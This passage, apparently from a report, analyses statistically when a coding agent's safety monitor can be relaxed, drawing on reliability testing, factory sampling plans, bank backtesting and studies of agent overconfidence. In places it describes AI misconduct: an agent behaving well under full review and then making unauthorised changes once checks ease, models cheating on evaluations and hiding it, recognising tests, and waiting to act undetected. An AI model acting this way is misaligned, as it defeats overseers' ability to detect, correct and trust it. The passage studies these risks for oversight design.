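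They apply the same reasoning to a development method that has worked every time so far. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The formula can also be applied to forecasting methods. The developer in the cost example was 90% sure that its prediction wasn't a hundred times too low, which eight earlier forecasts without an error of that size would justify. The monitor would stop being worth its cost only when the doubt fell to about 4%, which would take 23 such forecasts. Most people would start out thinking such a large error less than 50% likely, so they would need fewer. However, the formula treats every forecast as the same kind of attempt, and a forecast for a new kind of agent may be different.

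*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable, which again supports using separate safety mechanisms. This is a strong argument for keeping an independent monitor for failures that are too rare to test for and too harmful to accept.

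### Counting evidence from before the test

The rule of three does not use anything a developer knew before the test began. A Bayesian assessor would include that knowledge in a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when there are few or no failures, its invented details can determine the result.

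Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer *conservative Bayesian inference* as a way around this. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. For a clean run, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε. It puts the other 10% just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out, because a system that only just misses the requirement is the hardest bad system to detect. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then

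θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where θ is the prior confidence, here 0.9.

Prior evidence can greatly shorten the test. If assessors start out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under Kalra and Paddock's method. If they start out 10% confident, they need 476 million. For the coding agent, showing that the monitor isn't worth running would take 600,000 tasks without a failure. Starting with 90% confidence in the predicted rate would cut that to about 187,000 tasks, or one week, if reviewers recognised every failure.

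The saving depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it partly on how many similar systems proved sound after passing similar checks. They also suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify separately from the machine learning. A developer couldn't use evidence about that subsystem to justify removing it, because the confidence depends on the subsystem being there. If the 90% comes from the developer's own forecast, it assumes much of what the test was meant to check.

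No number of failure-free miles can establish a rate below ε, because the assessor claimed nothing about lower rates. The method also loses its advantage once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that Kalra and Paddock's method supports with 5 billion. Assessors also can't reuse the "worst" prior from one question for a different one, because the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit isn't the one that gives the highest average failure rate. Using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic.

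The formula also assumes that every mile has the same chance of failure, independently of the others. A thousand tasks in one customer's code may share the same quirks and so provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to correlated tests.

### What a new version does to the record

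A good record applies to the version of the system that produced it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that, for a service built on a language model, the assessed version includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (the standing instructions), the documents the system can look up, the filters, and the rules for routing requests, among other things. A change to any of these can undermine part of the assessment. The paper cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart.

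Littlewood and Strigini observe that even an attempted fix can make a program worse, by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the program for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. In some large systems, reliability eventually levels off because a further fix is as likely to do harm as good. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) makes the general point that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the record from before the change.

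Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the record carries over to a new version. Suppose version A of a car has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company replaces it with version B. If assessors are certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no more testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as A did. B can need more miles than A because assessors began with 90% confidence that A met a very demanding target, whereas they believe only that B is probably no worse than A.

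By the same formula, a developer with 99% confidence in the coding agent's next version would need about 60,000 clean tasks from it, or two days' work. A developer with 80% confidence would need about 515,000, or 19 days' work. If that developer released a new version every two weeks, it would never finish testing one version before releasing the next.

Zhao and colleagues reject an improving trend as a basis for safety decisions, because it doesn't mean that each update is an improvement. Even if every earlier release was better than the one before, as a developer might argue, the latest could make the system much worse, and a forecast based on the trend wouldn't reflect that until failures appeared.

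### Less monitoring, less evidence

All these methods need a count of failures, which in the example comes from the monitor. Reviewers recognise 80% of the failures they look at, so under full review the agent makes an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 failures up to and including the first one they detect. If they read a random 1% of transcripts, each failure has a 0.8% chance of detection, and the average rises to 125. These averages are the same whatever the failure rate, but a lower rate means the developer waits longer for the first detection.

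| True failures per year | Full review | 10% sample | 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 days | 15 months | 12.5 years |
| 100 | 5 days | 46 days | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 11 hours | 5 days | 46 days |

*Average time to the first detected failure*

At $20,000 each, 125 failures cost $2.5 million. If the agent made ten times as many unauthorised changes as predicted, a developer that had moved to a 1% sample would take 15 months on average to see the first one, unless a customer complained sooner.

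A year with no failures found in the 1% sample would prove very little. Reviewers would have read 100,000 transcripts and recognised 80% of any failures in them, equivalent to 80,000 fully reliable checks. By the rule of three, the agent could still be making up to 375 unauthorised changes a year, more than seven times the break-even figure. A 7.5% sample would lower that limit to 50.

### What a blocking monitor hides

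A monitor that blocks actions in real time causes the opposite problem by making the agent look safer than it is. Suppose the agent attempts ten unauthorised changes a year and the monitor blocks eight. A manager who sees damage from only two may decide that the agent is safe enough to work alone, even though the count is low partly because of the monitor.

Counting blocked actions instead doesn't solve this, because some of them would have been harmless. Self-driving car companies have the same difficulty when they count the times a safety driver takes over from the car. Kalra and Paddock mention that developers analyse these incidents afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the rate of takeovers as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic, or because the ride is uncomfortable.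 They also miss dangers that, by luck, cause no harm. As the car improves, drivers may pay less attention and trust it more, so takeovers can fall for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that publishes its takeover rate also has an incentive to reduce it, even in ways that don't make the car safer.

Software developers can run a blocked command on a copy of the customer's system and see what happens. This works well for a command that deletes a table, but less well for one that sends an email, because the email's effect depends on how the recipient reacts.

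### Dodge's plan for factories

Factories have long had a rule for moving between full inspection and sampling. H. F. Dodge published it in 1943 for goods that come off a production line one after another, and *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets it out:

1. Inspect every item until a fixed number in a row, the "clearing number", have no defect.
2. Then inspect only a fixed fraction of the items.
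3. On finding a defect, go back to inspecting every item.

The plan in Mikami's *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1956) is meant to hold the percentage of defective items that get through to a prescribed low figure. It works only if inspection doesn't destroy the item. Reading a transcript after the event meets this condition, but blocking a command arguably doesn't, because it prevents the outcome that the inspector wanted to observe.

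The coding agent's developer could review every transcript until it reaches a clearing number of 750,000 tasks in a row without a recognised failure, and then read only 1% of transcripts. A clean run of that length rules out the break-even rate. If reviewers recognise failures at a rate of d per task, and c is the chance that 750,000 tasks in a row pass without a recognised failure, full review lasts an average of (1 − c)/(d × c) tasks and the sampling that follows lasts an average of 1/(0.01 × d) tasks.

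| True failures per year | Average spell of full review | Average spell of sampling | Share of transcripts read | Failures missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks | 12.5 years | 1.8% | 9.9 |
| 50 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 17% | 43 |
| 100 | 5 years | 15 months | 80% | 36 |
| 1,000 | Practically permanent | 46 days | Almost 100% | 200 |

If the prediction is right, the developer reads under 2% of transcripts in the long run. Assuming costs fall in proportion, the monitor's annual cost drops from $800,000 to about $15,000. It still saves only about $3,000 a year, so it runs at a small loss. If the true rate is ten times higher than predicted, the rule brings back full review most of the time, without anyone having to admit that the forecast was wrong. This answers much of the cost argument for switching a monitor off, although the rule may take a long time to react if the rate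 rises while the developer is only sampling transcripts.

### Backtesting banks' own risk models

Bank regulators allow some banks to use their own models, which are very like internal capability models, to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Each day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators count the days on which the bank lost more, called "exceptions". The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) brought this comparison into the international rules. The current version, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sorts the results from 250 trading days into zones. The capital multipliers below come from a copy published by SIF, the Swiss government's office for international finance.

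| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Meaning | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | No sign of a problem | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | Doubtful, not conclusive | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | Almost certainly a faulty model | 2.00 |

A correct model has an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but chance alone will sometimes push it out of the green zone. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

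C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For k from 0 to 4, this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore lands outside green 10.8% of the time. Most of that is the 6.7% chance of exactly five exceptions, a figure that BIS gives too. It reaches red only about once in 4,000 tests.

The test is much worse at catching moderate errors. If losses exceed a model's prediction on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model is still placed in the green zone 44% of the time. This is why there is an amber zone. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank's rulebook, encourages banks in that zone to present more information about their models before the regulator acts.

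A bank in the green zone holds less capital than one in the red zone, but it still has to compare its predictions with its losses. An AI developer could make a similar arrangement, with lighter conditions after good forecasts but continued comparison of forecasts with outcomes.

The boundaries would have to change with the amount of review. The coding agent's developer predicts ten failures a year and expects to detect eight of them under full review. With a green zone of up to 11 detections, a correct forecast would fall outside the zone about 11% of the time, much as in banking. If the true failure rate were ten times higher, reviewers would find about 80 failures, well into the red zone. With a 1% sample, the expected number of detections is 0.08, so even one has to count as amber. A forecast that was ten times too low would still look green in 45% of years.

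### Assumptions that an AI agent breaks

Dodge assumed that the production process was "in statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines this as a constant chance of a defect, with each item independent of the rest. But an AI agent's failure rate can jump when the developer updates the model or a new kind of customer arrives. The developer could return to full review after every such change, as if reviewers had found a defect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* similarly proposes stating in advance which changes require a new assessment, with light monitoring between assessments.

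Both rules also depend on people seeing the failures. A bank's trading loss appears in its accounts whether or not anyone is testing the model, but an unauthorised change to code may go unnoticed for months, and reviewers can miss it even when they read the transcript. This is why the last row of the table for Dodge's plan has 200 missed failures even though reviewers read almost everything. If reviewers could not recognise some new kind of failure, the agent could fail that way thousands of times, pass its 750,000 "clean" tasks and move to sampling on schedule.

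Finally, an AI agent, unlike a machine part, may be able to behave differently when it is inspected less. For example, an agent could behave perfectly during full review, then make an unauthorised change in every task once sampling begins. It would only need to know that the developer had relaxed the checks, not which transcripts people read. It would make about 125 changes before reviewers caught one, then behave for 750,000 tasks and start again, making roughly 1,650 undetected changes a year. People can cause a milder version of this problem by giving an agent riskier work once they hear that it has earned lighter review.

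Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit on average defects when the process is not in statistical control, though the limit differs from the one Dodge calculated. In the example, there is a limit because each burst of bad behaviour ends at the first detection. If each failure costs $20,000, a burst costs about $2.5 million, which a large developer could survive, but at $20 million a failure it would cost $2.5 billion.

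## Experiments on how well AI systems and their developers predict what the systems can do

The coding agent's self-assessment could replace its monitor, with people checking only the tasks the agent rates as doubtful. In an encouraging early result, Kadavath and colleagues showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues point out in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that this result concerned factual recall, whereas an agent succeeds only if a long series of file edits, commands and tests works out. Their study and two others find that agents expect to succeed much more often than they do.

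### A calibration table worked by hand

Suppose the coding agent outputs a probability of success before each of 100 tasks, always 95%, 80% or 60%. Someone then grades the results.

| Stated chance | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 25 points |
| 80% | 40 | 6 | 15% | 65 points |
| 60% | 20 | 1 | 5% | 55 points |
| All tasks (average 82%) | 100 | 35 | 35% | 47 points |

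The agent predicts 82% on average and achieves 35%, so its overconfidence is 47 points. Researchers also report the *expected calibration error*, the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each row:

(40 × 25 + 40 × 65 + 20 × 55) / 100 = 47 points

The two figures match here because every gap is in the same direction.

To measure discrimination, pick one success and one failure at random and see which had the higher stated chance. There are 35 × 65 = 2,275 such pairs. The success has the higher figure in 28 × 53 + 6 × 19 = 1,598 of them, and the two tie in 559. If a tie counts as half, the success comes out ahead in

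(1,598 + 279.5) / 2,275 = 83% of pairs

The agent's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks its tasks, is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The agent therefore ranks its tasks well, although its probabilities are badly wrong.

The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The agent scores 0.40. An agent that predicted 35% for every task would score 0.23, even though its predictions wouldn't distinguish between tasks.

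If the developer had people check only tasks with a stated chance of success below 70%, they would check 20 tasks and find 19 of the 65 failures. The developer could do better by using the table to *recalibrate*, which means reading the agent's 95% as 70%, its 80% as 15% and its 60% as 5%. This doesn't change the order of the tasks, so the AUROC stays the same, but under the same rule people would now check 60 tasks and find 53 failures. The other 12 are among the tasks the agent was most confident about, and recalibration can't pick them out. Recalibration also requires that someone other than the agent has graded the earlier tasks and that the new tasks resemble them.

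### What agents predict about their own work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately tried to solve them. The researchers set the reasoning allowance to zero for models that can reason privately before answering, because those models could otherwise have solved a task before estimating their chance of success. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve.

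In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, earning $1 for each job it did correctly and losing $1 for each one it got wrong. The researchers chose jobs that it had a 50% chance of being able to do, and it could see the results of earlier jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. The models that improved did so mainly by turning down more jobs, and they became little better at choosing the ones they could do. After failing about half the time, all of them still predicted success rates above 50%. Their choices made sense given those predictions, so the poor results came from overconfidence.

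In the third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from open-source projects. After each use of a tool, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the model learned more about the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Late in the work, they were worse at ranking tasks by their chance of success than they had been at the start, while most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at it.

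Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose tasks typically require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model made the estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. This copy could read files but not run anything. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

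| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

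Seeing the finished code didn't help the models rank tasks by their chance of success. All three did slightly better before any work had begun, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible solution is falsely reassuring. On one task, a model initially gave a 45% chance of success because nobody had told it the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the code, but the code failed.

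Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell about as much on tasks it completed successfully as on tasks it failed, so growing doubt doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is failing. The Sonnet models in the earlier experiment erred in the opposite direction, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the model, the tasks or how the question was asked.

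Looking for bugs lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points but cost a little over twice as much per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates dropped by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so looking for bugs did not help distinguish them. Simple recalibration reduced the model's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. With an AUROC of 0.58, however, the recalibrated model would give most tasks about a 35% chance of success. Those estimates would be accurate on average but nearly useless for deciding which tasks to check. For the other two models, the estimates dropped more on failures than on successes, which would help identify failures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

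These results are discouraging for a developer who wants to replace a monitor with self-assessment. In the ordinary review after the work, 72% of the estimated chances of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so people who checked only tasks with lower estimates would have missed those failures. After the bug hunt, they would have missed 45% of failures. Consulting several models wouldn't have fixed this either. In 87% of cases, the three models, each from a different developer, agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

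*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured the true success rate more carefully than the other studies by having each model try every task 32 times. It compared GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, with two small models that can run on a consumer device. The tasks involved using a computer through typed commands. Each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates of its success rate, which the researchers averaged.

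| | Overconfidence on TBLite | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none of its attempts. On the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell by more.

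All three studies measure whether an agent completes its task, not whether it does harm in the process. The coding agent could finish a database migration and pass every test but still make an unauthorised change, which an accurate estimate of its chance of finishing would not reveal.

### Running a test again with more help

Developers estimate what a system can do mostly by testing it, but the scores can be wrong. If a score is too low, a developer may claim that an agent can't carry out a cyberattack when it can, and if it is too high, the developer may trust the agent with work it will get wrong. Some of these errors appear only after release, but developers and outside testers can find others beforehand in several ways.

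Testers can repeat the test with better prompts, better tools or more computing power. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of *tokens*, the pieces of text it reads and writes. The study allowed 10 to 1,000 times the usual number. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, that the longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs. A fixed allowance therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the most important for judging dangerous abilities. The Decoder reports that extra computing power raised success rates in AISI's tests by up to 25%, and that newer models gained more than older ones. A test that gives this year's model the allowance that was large enough for last year's could therefore badly underestimate what it can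 do.

More computing doesn't always improve an agent's results. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes 21 runs that had stopped at a limit of 5 million tokens and were repeated without one. Some agents did much better, but many of the weak results weren't caused by the limit. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more of Cybench, a set of security problems, as they spent more. On the defensive tasks of BOTS v1, however, the best-scoring model spent less than several of its rivals.

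A model's score also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. When Suvarna and colleagues tried four harnesses, GLM-5.2 scored between 72.8% and 84.2%, and Qwen3.5-9B between 25.0% and 43.1%. Neither model did best on the harness that was worst for the other. A developer who tests with a single harness may even rank two models wrongly. To forecast real use, a developer needs the score from the harness that customers will have.

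Repeating a test in this way can show that a model is more capable than its developer thought, but not that the developer has found the limit, because someone may later come up with a better prompt. It also reproduces any mistake in the test itself. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the outside research group CAIS describes matching the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The match was good evidence that OpenAI had run the benchmark correctly, but many of its tasks turned out to be broken.

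### Auditing the benchmark

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In most of the flawed problems, the automated tests rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions, so correct solutions that used a different name failed.

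That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining gap to 100% was largely due to faulty grading.

The audit also found that the benchmark overstated models' abilities on some problems. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they must have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the instructions omitted. Because the benchmark also understated models' abilities on other problems, nobody could tell from the overall score how far the errors cancelled out.

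OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers saw this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

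An audit can show that a score is wrong and in which direction, but auditors find flaws only where they look. The first audit examined problems that a strong model tended to fail, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. In the second audit, the auditors did not further review the 445 tasks that passed the filter. Even if auditors confirm that every task is fair, they may not learn whether the tasks resemble customers' work or whether the agent changes something that no test checks.

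The audits also cast some doubt on the self-assessment studies, because two of those studies used the audited benchmarks. If an agent correctly says that its code works but a faulty test rejects it, the researchers will record overconfidence. For example, if 30 of the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions from every agent, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The gap between the agents' predictions after the work and their success rates would shrink from 38 points to 8 for GPT, from 55 to 25 for Gemini and from 34 to 4 for Claude.

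This is an extreme case, because some broken tests are too lenient and agents do pass some of the broken tasks. The best models now score 80.3% on the benchmark, but they could score at most 70% if they failed all of the broken 30%. Faulty grading on this benchmark also can't explain the results of Suvarna and colleagues or the first two experiments of Barkan and colleagues, which used other benchmarks. The finding that agents are overconfident is still sound, but the gap between 77% and 22% is probably too large.

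### Scoring the same runs by different rules

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its *50% time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

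| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model and its attempts are the same in each row, yet the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end of the interval for the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take a person eight hours or more.

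The right row to use depends on the purpose. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone assessing whether the model could break out of a restricted environment might be more interested in the cheating than in the software. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Rescoring shows how much an estimate depends on how testers score cheating, which a single published number would hide. It works only on the cheating that testers detect, so an exploit that looks like honest work counts as a success under every rule. The Decoder reports that every leading model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, for example by looking up solutions online.

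METR had no reliable figure of its own, so it relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places the model below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Their agreement is weaker support than two separate measurements would be. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its report, though METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result.

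Such forecasts sometimes succeed. After testing GPT-5, METR predicted that small improvements on similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. A few months later, it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, found a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and concluded that the new model was indeed a low-risk step. METR could check its forecast only because it also tested the later model.

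### Looking for signs that a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. If it can tell the two apart, the test may measure only how it behaves when tested. Suppose the coding agent recognises nine out of ten simulated tasks and never makes an unauthorised change in those. If the measured rate is one in a million, the rate in real use would be ten in a million, or 100 unauthorised changes a year, which is twice the break-even figure for the monitor.

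A developer can look for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts and comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't. Tasks that look artificial may also differ in other ways, so a fairer comparison is to run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic names, files and dates. If behaviour changes between the two, the developer should base its forecast on the realistic version. Replaying real users' conversations, as OpenAI does, should make a test harder to spot, though an agent that can explore its surroundings has more chances to notice that a database or website is fake.

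There is little direct evidence on this. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and saw "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", but gave no estimate of how much this affected the results. Both methods would also miss a model that recognises tests without writing so and behaves the same in the realistic version because it recognises that as a test too.

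METR found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour, such as cheating and hiding it, was fairly easy to see, because OpenAI's checks would then probably have caught something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Testing before release can't settle whether such a model has improved or is avoiding detection. That takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, and METR lists OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use among the practices that brought the relevant incidents to light.

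### Whether self-assessment is improving

A supporter of removing monitors could accept all of this but argue that agents will soon get better at judging their own abilities, and some evidence supports that. In the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the more capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, and their ranking of tasks appeared to improve too. In the second experiment, several models learned from failure. Barkan and colleagues also warn that calibration could improve quickly.

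But the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and most of the Claude models were worse at ranking tasks than several of the Llama and GPT models. Models with more reasoning were no better than the others at judging their progress on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than all the Claude models in that study, was still 34 points overconfident when Kaddour and colleagues tested it on harder work, though faulty tests may account for some of the overconfidence.

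In *Blind Spots*, the larger model was less overconfident than the smaller one, but only because it succeeded more often. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about 80% success and achieved 42%, while GLM-5.2 predicted about 86% and achieved 73%. Average calibration should therefore improve as agents become more capable, even if they learn nothing about their limits. GLM-5.2 is also some way behind the leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which reach 87.4%, so the study can't show how well the best systems judge themselves.

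Developers could also train agents to be calibrated, and Kaddour and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues (2025) that adds a reward for calibration to a model's training. The Brier score shows why such a reward can work. If an agent's true chance of success is p and it states q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent says, so the agent gets the best score by stating its true chance, q = p. None of the three studies of agents tested this kind of training. They simply asked agents for their estimates, so the results are evidence about today's agents but provide little evidence about what training could achieve.

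For ordinary task success, then, trained self-assessment may well become good enough to decide which work people should look at first. The case for it is much weaker for unauthorised changes. Training needs examples with known outcomes, and the agent is predicted to make only one such change per million tasks. An agent that always put the chance of an unauthorised change at zero would have an average Brier score of 0.000001, compared with 0 for an agent that foresaw every one, so training would barely favour the second agent. The developer could add planted cases to the training data, but the agent might then learn to recognise only the planted kind.

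Better self-assessment would also help an agent trying to evade its monitors. Barkan and colleagues note that an AI that deliberately scores below its ability has to know which questions it can answer, and an overconfident one will miss its target by enough for testers to notice. An agent trying to get around oversight also needs to know what it can do, because one failure can give it away. If it could accurately predict when it would get caught, it could wait for a chance to act undetected.

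## Experiments on whether monitors catch what the system gets wrong

The rule for keeping or dropping the coding agent's monitor depends on the monitor's coverage, which the example puts at 80%. Coverage depends on which mistakes the system makes, and further training changes those mistakes, so a developer can't assume that one measurement will hold for later versions. If it did hold, the developer could estimate each new version's failure rate and multiply it by the 20% that the monitor misses, which would take much less testing than measuring the harm that gets through. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution illusory.

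### A safer driver and a less effective monitor

Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, and saved it at five stages of training. They paired each version with the same monitor, which ran on ordinary code with no machine learning. The monitor tracked objects ahead using a laser sensor that the network didn't have, and braked if the car came too close to an object to stop safely.

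The team built 2,400 scenarios from 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each version of the driver first attempted every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Otherwise, a false alarm early in the trip might have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. These are the results in the default traffic:

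| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes prevented per km | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.125 |

From stage 1 to stage 2, training nearly halved both the crashes that the monitor could prevent and those it couldn't, so the monitor could still prevent the same share of crashes. From stage 2 to stage 5, the driver's own crash rate fell by 42%, but only because there were fewer of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent became slightly more common, so the car with its monitor was no safer than before.

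The increase in the default traffic is too small to mean much, but it was larger with twice as many vehicles on the road. In that traffic, the stage 5 driver crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 driver when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Averaged over the four traffic levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. A prediction based on the coverage measured at stage 2 would have been 0.107 per km, which is 39% too low.

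This result arose because the monitor became worse suited to the mistakes that were left. Shared components can't explain it, because the monitor had its own sensor and wasn't trained on any of the driver's data.

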